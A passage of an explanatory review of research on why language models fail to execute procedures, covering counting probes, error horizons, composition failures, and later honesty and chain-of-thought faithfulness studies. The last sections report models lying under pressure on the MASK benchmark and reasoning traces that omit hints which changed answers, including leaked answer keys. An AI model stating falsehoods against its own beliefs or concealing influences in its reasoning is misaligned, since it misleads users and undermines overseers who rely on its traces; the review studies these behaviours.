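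Edits further back in the text did change the count. Dai and Fan took the part of the hidden states that changes most from one item to the next and shifted it at many item positions at once, so that the tenth item, for example, resembled the fourteenth. If the answer fully followed the edit, a shift of four would raise it by four, which is a slope of 1. The highest slopes were 0.52 in Gemma 4 26B, 0.43 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. In the other three models, no tested layer had a slope above 0.07. Random changes of the same size mostly had no effect or moved the answer in the opposite direction, though at a second layer of gpt-oss-20b they produced a slope of 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the real shift. Beyond each model's limit, the effect almost disappeared.

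These three models therefore use something at the item positions that increases with the count. But in a row of identical items, the fourteenth differs from the tenth in position as well as count, so the shift changes both.

Another experiment separates the two a little better. Suppose a model reads 20 items, researchers replace the hidden states of the last few with those from a 30-item sequence, and 5 more items follow. The model should answer 35 if it continues from the replaced states and 25 if it goes back to the text. When the states of the last eight items were replaced, gpt-oss-20b continued from the new states in 10 of 13 cases, compared with 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. When the new states came from a sequence with the same count but a different place in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b's answer didn't change in any of eight cases. The states therefore carry more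 than their place in the prompt, but they could still be carrying the distance from the start of the list rather than a count.

Only mixed sequences can separate count from length. Dai and Fan scattered a varying number of target items among other items and varied the total length independently. Separate probes could decode the count (R² of 0.70 to 0.99) and the length (0.37 to 1.00), mostly along quite different directions. So the models represent something about the count that isn't length. But probes trained on identical items didn't work on the mixed sequences, which suggests that they had decoded something other than a general count. The count probes trained on mixed sequences were exactly right in only 19–29% of cases. They were more accurate than the model's own answers in three of the six models, by 3 to 16 percentage points, and less accurate in the other three.

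### Present, used or overwritten

These experiments support three claims of increasing strength.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Best evidence from counting |
|---|---|---|
| The count is *present* | A probe works on new cases in which position and length don't give the count away | Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, for an approximate count |
| The model *uses* it | Changing the state changes the answer by about the predicted amount, and random changes of equal size don't | Dai and Fan's shifts and replacements at the item positions, in three of six models |
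| A component *overwrites* it | The right answer leads before the component and trails after it, and removing the component restores it | Venkatesh's ablation in Llama-3.2-3B, for some list lengths |

The evidence for overwriting is the weakest. In Llama-3.2-1B, the right answer was not in the lead before the MLP suspected of overwriting it, and removing that MLP did not bring it back. A fair test would choose a component using lists of some lengths, then ablate it and count the right answers on lists of other lengths. The test would include lists the model normally gets right, because ablating a component may correct some answers and spoil others.

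A claim that information is "present but not used" needs more evidence than it often gets. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe of the final layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time. The paper presents this as support for the idea that the value was present but not used. The probe shows that the final state distinguishes the right value, but the model may have used that value to raise the right answer's logit, just not enough to exceed a competitor's. Dai and Fan's edits are also limited evidence. They show that the models don't use one particular direction at one position, but three of the same models respond to changes in the count a few tokens earlier.

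## Why do models fail at procedures they can describe?

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, could explain that to compare two decimal numbers, you align the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. But *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the model said 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also said 9.11 is greater, and justified it by referring to software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

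Developers have replaced both models several times since, so the example doesn't show how often today's models get decimals wrong. But newer models still fail at simple procedures that go on for long enough. Claude Fable 5, for example, lost count beyond 317 items in Dai and Fan's tests.

Not knowing the procedure can't explain such failures if the model can state it. Zhang's explanation consists of three claims:

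- *Representation*: a token's embedding averages over all the contexts in which the token appeared during training. Since "9.11" is also a date and a version number, the model doesn't reliably treat it as a number.
- *Computation*: MLPs can't calculate exactly, so training fills them with memorised patterns that link problems to results.
- *Instruction and execution*: next-token prediction treats explanations and calculations as two kinds of text to imitate, and nothing makes the model use one to carry out the other.

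Zhang compares the result to a split brain, in which one half can describe an action that the other can't perform.

### Testing the split-brain thesis

Ambiguity may explain why a model sometimes misreads 9.11, but Zhang's evidence doesn't show that models can't represent numbers properly. Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, continue "9.11 is a" and "9.9 is a". It continued the first with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and the second with words such as "number" and "decimal". But "9.11 is a" provides no mathematical context, whereas a question about which number is greater does. The model's embeddings also put "10" closer to "1" than to "9", but embeddings are only the input to the first layer, and later layers adjust them to the context. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the hidden states of three other models arrange numbers in order along a helix.

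Zhang's boldest claim is that the architecture makes exact calculation impossible. Zhang argues that when a model completes "43 × 78 =", attention can only average what is already in the prompt, so the MLPs have to produce 3354. A classic MLP computes a function made of straight pieces, which can't match multiplication exactly. But the model only has to give the right token the highest logit, and a good approximation can do that over a limited range of numbers. Zhang also acknowledges that the argument may not apply to other types of MLP. Llama 2, the model in Zhang's experiments, uses another type, which multiplies intermediate values with each other.

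Zhang also uses complexity theory to support the claim. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length. Multiplication is in this class, although Zhang says it isn't. Multiplying two binary numbers means adding shifted copies of one of them, and adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out multiplication, though this doesn't prove that trained models multiply well.

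The experimental evidence for memorised patterns is weak too. In LLaMA-2-7B, the similarity between each layer's hidden state and the final hidden state rose gradually from about 0.07 to 0.48 during both addition and multiplication. Zhang reads this as a sign of pattern fitting. However, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so we would expect the similarity to rise gradually whatever method the model uses.

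To show that instruction and execution follow separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), an equation ("56 × 76 = 4256") and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang plotted LLaMA2-7B-chat's vectors for these texts with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map that is designed to keep similar points together. The explanations formed clusters apart from the other two forms. The distances between the average vectors showed the same separation.

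But the explanations also differ from the equations in length, vocabulary and style, so their vectors would probably differ even if the model used the same components to explain and to calculate. A better test would be to ablate the attention heads that matter most when a model compares two decimals and see whether its worked explanations also go wrong. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku are stronger evidence for this claim than Zhang's maps, because they show that the model adds by one method and describes another.

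Zhang's own example also complicates the thesis. In its explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through the same comparison and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11, so it could carry out the procedure when it wrote out the steps first. In the wrong reply, it apparently gave its answer before the justification. It named 9.11 as the larger number even though it noted that 90 is greater than 11.

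### What written steps add

Zhang restricts the analysis to models that use neither tools nor written reasoning. This matters because written steps increase what a transformer can compute. As Zhang reports, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem solvable by a circuit with T logic gates. In effect, each written step gives the model another run through its layers.

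To multiply 742 × 89, a model can write 742 × 9 = 6,678, then 742 × 80 = 59,360, then the sum, 66,038, so no single run has to produce the whole product. A model can also work in steps on a puzzle that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus often got wrong: if Alice has four sisters and one brother, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. Zhang notes that models trained to reason can solve the puzzle.

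Zhang calls such steps a compensation and not a cure, since they work around the limits of a single run without removing them. That is accurate, but it reduces the thesis from "models can't reliably execute procedures" to the much weaker "models can't reliably execute long procedures in one run", which is what one would expect from the experiments on two-step questions. The proof shows what some transformer could do with enough steps, but it doesn't show how many steps a trained model can take before it makes a mistake.

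### Only the execution can go wrong

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving models both the facts and the plan. The facts are a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total.

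Suppose the dictionary contains

alarm = 88, coach = −31, doubt = −64, cable = −32

If the first turn gives "alarm" and "coach", the right answer is 88 − 31 = 57. If the next turn gives "doubt" and "cable", the answer becomes 57 − 64 − 32 = −39. The model doesn't have to recall anything from its parameters or decide what to do next, so if it understands the task, a wrong total must be a mistake in execution.

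Sinha and colleagues first worked out what to expect from a simple model of errors. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Then the probability of completing H steps without an error is

p × p × ... × p = p^H

The *horizon* is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), so

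H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right (p = 0.99) has a horizon H of ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps. When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, if errors are independent. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps, and doubling it again takes only another quarter of a percentage point. A test of single steps would show progress slowing down while the length of task the model can complete grows exponentially. The research organisation METR observed exponential growth in software tasks, where the length that leading models completed half the time doubled about every seven months.

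### Why accuracy falls

In their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and answered without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

According to the formula, a horizon of 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%. But Qwen3-32B started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. The larger models in each family also lasted much longer, although the smaller ones were almost as good in the first turn.

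In separate tests, the models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers, as long as they didn't have to keep a total. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the values. The models could therefore do each part of a step but had trouble keeping the total up to date, especially while doing something else.

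A small share of the failures came from the required format. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote a whole sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the result belonged. Sinha and colleagues counted this as an error because the models weren't allowed to write out their steps in this experiment.

Accuracy could have been falling because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

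Both reasons mattered. Even with an entirely correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, even in the largest models. The researchers changed the errors while keeping the number of turns the same, so this is causal evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce likely text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

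Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show the effect: their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the mistakes didn't lower accuracy. Training may also have helped, since reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only in tasks like this one, where the next total doesn't depend on anything further back.

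The formula's assumption of a constant error rate is therefore wrong for models that answer directly, and it makes their horizons look longer than they are. Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed attempts by AI agents to research questions, shop online and act in a simulated household. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such tasks count as correct is partly subjective.

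### How many steps in one reply?

The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number that they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a reasoning trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with roughly 670 billion and a trillion parameters, couldn't manage more than six. With a trace, the leading models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Steps in one reply |
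|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These records are more than a year old, and newer models have replaced all four. They also require 80% success, a stricter threshold than the 50% in the earlier experiment. If GPT-5's error rate had been constant, an 80% chance of completing 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 9,750 steps.

The benefit of reasoning is much clearer here than in Dai and Fan's counting tests, perhaps because the model can refer to each value by its word in its reasoning trace.

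Sinha and colleagues note that adding up a list is in TC⁰, so a future model might learn to do it in one run, and this version of their test may not always require step-by-step work. They therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, a problem that complexity theorists generally believe is outside TC⁰. The models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices without a trace, but they could multiply many more with one.

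### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini puzzles of increasing size. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely at larger ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion.

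Sinha and colleagues reply that the models knew the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong, but failed to execute it fully. The horizon formula shows how execution errors could look like a collapse. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right at every puzzle size would solve a puzzle with 7 disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, one with 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and one with 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time.

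Zhang describes a different test, reported in a published comment on the paper. Models had to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Several models did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The full list has 32,767 moves, which would take more than 130,000 tokens at four tokens per move.

However, many textbooks include programs for Tower of Hanoi, so a model could reproduce one from memory. The result shows that the models can state the procedure, which is the undisputed half of Zhang's thesis, but not that they could carry it out themselves.

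Both sides can therefore accept most of the evidence. They disagree about whether failing to carry out a thousand moves counts as a failure of *reasoning*, much as researchers disagreed about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. I think Sinha and colleagues are right that the collapse alone isn't evidence that the model lacks a plan. But their argument is strongest for Tower of Hanoi, where one simple rule determines every move, and weaker for puzzles that a model has to solve by searching.

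### When the search goes wrong

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue that reasoning models often search badly. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be done as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). It tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times, although it had already found that the result was wrong. Another model, QwQ-32B, repeated the same two attempts about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Both models had the facts they needed and calculated correctly, but they failed to keep track of what they had already tried.

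The researchers had models write their reasoning in a fixed format and sorted the mistakes into three groups:

- *Invalid exploration*: the model leaves the problem's boundaries, skips part of the search or goes back to the wrong point.
- *Unnecessary exploration*: it repeats earlier attempts or gets stuck in a loop.
- *Evaluation errors*: it uses outdated information, miscalculates, or gives a final answer that contradicts its own trace.

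Of these, miscalculation is closest to what Sinha and colleagues measure. A model that skips part of a search may have planned badly, and their test rules out bad planning by supplying the plan.

Lu and his co-authors also show how bad searching can stay hidden in easy tests. Suppose that finding a solution takes d two-way decisions, that there are m solutions, and that at each decision the model keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability q. Treating the solutions as independent, the chance of finding at least one is

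P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, P is over 99.9% for 5 decisions, 77% for 20 and 15% for 40. A benchmark of short problems with many solutions would therefore make the model look almost perfect.

In their main measurement, six reasoning models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. The share they found fell as the number of orderings grew, even for o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. But a longer list also gives a model more chances to make mistakes even when its plan is perfect, so this result doesn't separate bad searching from bad execution. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two more directly by probing a small model, and found that many of its unnecessary steps began as errors in the plan.

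### Following a machine's rules

Another way to test execution is to give a model an exact description of a machine and ask what it will do. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), Dong, Xiao and colleagues did this with automata, abstract machines that read symbols and follow a table of rules. Under a typical rule, if the machine is in state q0 and reads an *a*, it writes an *X*, moves one place to the right and changes to state q1. The best of 12 models, o3, got every part of the answer right in only 28% of 115 tasks.

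To find out why, Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 grade seven models' wrong answers from 1 to 5. The models scored between 3.65 and 4.38 for understanding the terminology and between 2.96 and 3.98 for applying the transition rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the rules but fail to execute them.

All seven models scored lower on the rules than on the terminology, but the evidence is weak. The differences range from 0.16 to 0.88 points, and a single language model graded all the answers, including its own. Zhang's example also shows that using a term correctly doesn't guarantee understanding.

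Some failures may also come from errors in the tasks. In Dong and colleagues' sample task, a machine checks whether "abba" reads the same in both directions, and the model has to give the exact number of steps. But the machine's table contains two conflicting rules for reading an *a* in state q1. Under one, the machine moves right and stays in q1. Under the other, it writes a *Z*, moves left and changes to q3. Even a model that knows how to follow rules has to guess which one applies.

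### Running programs by hand

Programs avoid this ambiguity because researchers can run them to find the right output. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four reasoning models could predict the output of 427 short Python programs, each with 12 inputs. The models were right in about 85–98% of cases, depending on the type of input and the source of the programs. For the rest, the researchers read the reasoning traces, marked where each one first departed from what the program does, and sorted the errors into nine types.

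Computation errors were by far the most common, accounting for about 670 of roughly 1,420 failures on valid inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, which made every later result that depended on it wrong. It also counted 96 elements in a list of 50 *a*'s and 50 *b*'s. Only about 90 failures were errors in following the program's loops and conditions, which are closer to misunderstanding the procedure. Giving models a tool for the calculations corrected 58% of the computation errors the researchers tried it on.

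About 8% of the failures fell into a category called "misreporting final output". In one of these, Gemini followed the program correctly to the string "aaayyyaba" but then reported "aaayyyaab". This is better evidence that a model can reach a right result and still give a wrong answer than most claims about hidden states, because the right string appears in the text and no probe is needed to find it. Those claims describe a different kind of failure, though, since here the model made the error while copying its own text.

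The researchers read each trace and used nine categories to summarise why it went wrong as a whole. The categories don't show what happened inside the network. A wrong sum could come from a miscalculation within one run or from a failure to retrieve the right number from earlier in the text.

### Known facts, wrong combination

In these tests the prompt supplied the facts, whereas *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies how models combine facts from their own parameters. In a typical question, the model has to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in chronological order. A model that gets this wrong might not know the dates, or might know them and still fail to sort them.

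To rule out missing knowledge, Yu and colleagues counted a question only if the model gave each fact correctly in several different wordings and answered each part of the question correctly when asked separately. The model's *residual failure rate* is the share of these questions that it still gets wrong. Earlier studies often asked for each fact only once, which is a weaker test because a single right answer might be luck.

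Knowing individual facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% of questions that required combining two facts, 70% with four and 81% with eight. Three models knew the individual facts about equally well, but on two-fact questions Qwen3-8B failed on none, Qwen2.5 on 12% and DeepHermes-3 on 47%. The groups are small, with only 19 questions for DeepHermes, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

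Putting the facts in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Yu and colleagues wrote questions about invented families, places and numbers, and supplied every fact. Qwen2.5 answered all the separate parts correctly for only 36 of 165 questions, and it still got most of those 36 wrong when asked the whole question. The paper gives a failure rate of 89%, but its results for the five types of question add up to 28 failures, or 78%.

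The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on questions with two and four facts. Residual failures on questions with four facts fell from 70% to 25%, while the model's knowledge of the individual facts hardly changed. The model may have practised on the test questions, which would weaken what otherwise looks like strong evidence that the difficulty lay in combining facts. The training set had 120 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has with two and four facts, and the sizes of the larger training sets also match the benchmark's numbers. Practice on the test questions would also explain why failures on questions with eight facts, which were not in this training set, fell only from 81% to 74%.

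### Real errors and faults in the test

Yu and colleagues examined 251 failures from two additional sets of questions, all of which had passed both checks. They classified 181 (72%) as real composition errors and 70 (28%) as formatting or scoring faults, where the model's reasoning was mostly right but its answer was malformed or marked incorrectly.

| Type | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong order or wrong time boundary | 88 |
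| Wrong kind of answer | 31 |
| Refusal to answer for lack of evidence | 27 |
| Loss of an intermediate result | 25 |
| Mix-up of which fact belongs to what | 10 |
| Fault of format or scoring | 70 |

The figure of 181 is probably too high because it includes 27 cases in which the model declined to answer, following the prompt's instruction to do so when uncertain. In those cases, the model may have been able to combine the facts but too cautious to answer.

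Some of the paper's examples of composition errors are also doubtful. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3 answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which is a correct answer to the question as printed. The researchers counted it as a failure because the expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another question asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb. The expected answer is the French Revolution, which came before both.

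The automatic grader also inflates the measured failure rates. Yu and colleagues compared its grades with a human's on 225 answers. When the grader accepted an answer, the human agreed 89% of the time, but the grader accepted only about 57% of the answers the human judged correct. They therefore describe their failure rates as upper limits.

Even so, the failures can't all be faults of the test. When Yu and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, it correctly answered 23 of 32 questions that it had failed without reasoning, using the same facts, questions and answer key. Some of those 23 may have failed the first time only because the answer was badly formatted. But the model already knew the facts, so in the other cases writing out more steps most likely helped it combine them.

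## Does what a model writes show what it believes and how it reasoned?

Abdollahi and colleagues located errors by reading reasoning traces, which works only if a trace shows how the model reached its answer. Users make a different assumption when they take a model's statements as a guide to what it has stored. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A model might print that the Colosseum is in Milan because its instructions lead it to, although it prints Rome in every other conversation. Or it might correctly print Rome and support it with an argument that played no part in producing the answer.

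### Statements under pressure

Most tests of truthfulness compare a model's answers with the facts, so models that know more get higher scores. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements without pressure. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, and a lie as a statement that contradicts this belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

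MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. In a separate conversation, a prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
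3. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

Suppose one model gives 11.4% when asked neutrally and 4% in the press statement. It is accurate, but it lied. A second model gives 9% both times, so it is inaccurate but honest. The honesty score is

honesty = 1 − lies / all examples

Among 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The pattern was similar when the researchers left out the examples in which a model had no belief. Those examples might explain some of the fall in honesty, because a model without a belief can't lie and larger models gave more consistent answers to the neutral questions.

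The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

Missing knowledge can't explain these false statements, since the same model gives a different answer when asked neutrally. But MASK compares separate conversations, so it doesn't show that the model's hidden states contained the true answer when it wrote the false one.

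The word "lie" is also open to dispute. Ren and colleagues wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios rather than testing for it in the model. In the benchmark's private portion, 27% of the examples include instructions that give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Another 20.6% ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. About half of the prompts for disinformation ask for it directly. A model that complies is following instructions, and the person who gave them isn't deceived. MASK therefore partly measures how readily a model follows instructions.

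### Are newer models more honest?

Scores have risen a lot since the original paper. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the top honesty score is 96.28%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.33%, and GPT-4o scores 60.07%. In September 2025, the top score on an earlier version of the page, Scale AI's *MASK*, was already 96.13%, so there is little room left to tell the best models apart. The effect of reasoning varies by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.13% with reasoning and 72.27% without it, but o3-mini scores between 46.80% and 49.73% across its three reasoning settings.

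The score counts responses as honest when the model is evasive or has no belief on the matter, and Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25–35% of responses. Excluding them lowers some models' scores much more than others. If they made up 30% of GPT-4o's responses, another 30% would be openly honest and 40% would be lies. The model would then have been honest in 43% of the cases where it had a belief and committed itself to an answer. The same calculation for the top score gives 95%.

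The blog post *smarter models lie less* concludes from such scores that more capable models are more honest, but adds that they may have learned to recognise a test. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that most of seven newer models fit the original trend, in which honesty falls as training compute rises. But two are far more honest than the trend predicts, and they are also among the most accurate. Scale alone would be hard pressed to explain this, so how developers train a model after its first round of training probably matters more.

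### Stated confidence

A model can also misstate how sure it is. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. The questions covered ordinary facts, true facts that sound false (such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped), and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models reported the highest confidence on the plausible inventions. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.36, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

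The probabilities of the tokens did better. Mason and Anand measured the entropy at each token,

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. If YES has a probability of 0.73 and NO has 0.27, H is 0.58. If YES has 0.99 and NO has 0.01, H is 0.06. On 200 questions, half of which had no correct answer except to decline, entropy separated good responses from bad ones with an AUC of 0.757.

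Mason and Anand argue that text alone can't reveal whether a model is inventing. They prove that if a true answer and an invented one look identical to a supervisor who lacks the resources to check them, the supervisor's feedback can't teach a model to treat the two differently. The proof is sound given that assumption, but their own measurements suggest that true and invented answers look different in practice. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28, which means that invented answers tended to have higher stated confidence than true ones. Reversing the ranking gives an AUC of 0.72, so stated confidence was still informative. Answer length alone had an AUC of 0.63.

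The reversal may also be due in large part to the questions, which were chosen to tempt models into inventing things. In the forecasting study discussed earlier, a model's stated probabilities were too high but still ranked right predictions above wrong ones fairly well. Entropy can also be misleading. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, probably because a model can easily continue the format of a citation without recalling a real publication. Low entropy means that the model gives high probability to certain next tokens, which can happen whether or not the resulting text is true.

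### A trace is output that becomes input

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe how a model M answers a question x in two steps. It first draws a trace c, then an answer y:

c ~ M(· | x)

y ~ M(· | x, c)

The trace is therefore both output and part of the computation. Information from the question can reach the answer directly or through the trace.

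An explanation that a model writes after its answer, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it did addition, can't have helped produce that answer. A reasoning trace written before the answer may have helped, but its words don't necessarily describe how, since even a meaningless trace can aid recall.

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it matches the reasoning that produced the answer. They can't observe that reasoning directly and in full, so they rely on two kinds of test. They can add something to the question that is meant to influence the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, or change the trace and check whether the answer changes.

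### Hints that a trace leaves out

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the hint experiments back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with models trained to reason. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Where reinforcement learning had increased the use of hints, the written reasoning mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

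Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Models made 10,276 such switches with the five hints written as text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each of these traces acknowledged relying on the hint. On average, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variation in this rate between models.

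A second method counted any trace containing certain keywords as acknowledging the hint, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
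| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but the Claude judge counted only about half as admitting that the opinion mattered. In a trace, the model might note the opinion, say it will work the problem out independently and then argue for the professor's answer. A reader of that trace would at least know about the hint. Because the methods can disagree this much, comparisons between studies are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a more lenient judge.

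A simpler possible explanation for the low figure for the first hint is that some switches happened by chance when the prompt changed, so the model had no influence to report in its trace. If 3% of the roughly 6,000 runs per hint switched to the suggested option by chance, that would be about 180 cases, which is over a quarter of the 650 switches for the first hint but under 6% of the 3,232 for the last.

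Keywords about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt was to select exactly one answer, so many replies may have contained little explanation of any kind.

### Can a trace leave out an influence and still matter?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint experiments count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over billions of parameters. They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't acknowledge it. They then tested whether those traces mattered.

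In one test, researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60%. With two larger models, the highest figure was 72%. When the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it without ever mentioning the hint. Many of the other traces made no difference to the answer.

Another test separates the two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the suggested option, and let the subscript h mark a question with the hint or a trace written in response to it. Then

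direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

For example, suppose the suggested option has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the trace the model wrote without it raises the probability to 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.25. Leaving the hint out of the question but using the trace the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

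When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't acknowledge the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when the metadata revealed the answer, and smaller when black squares subtly marked the suggested option. In Qwen3-32B, traces written in response to the metadata hint lowered the probability of the suggested option.

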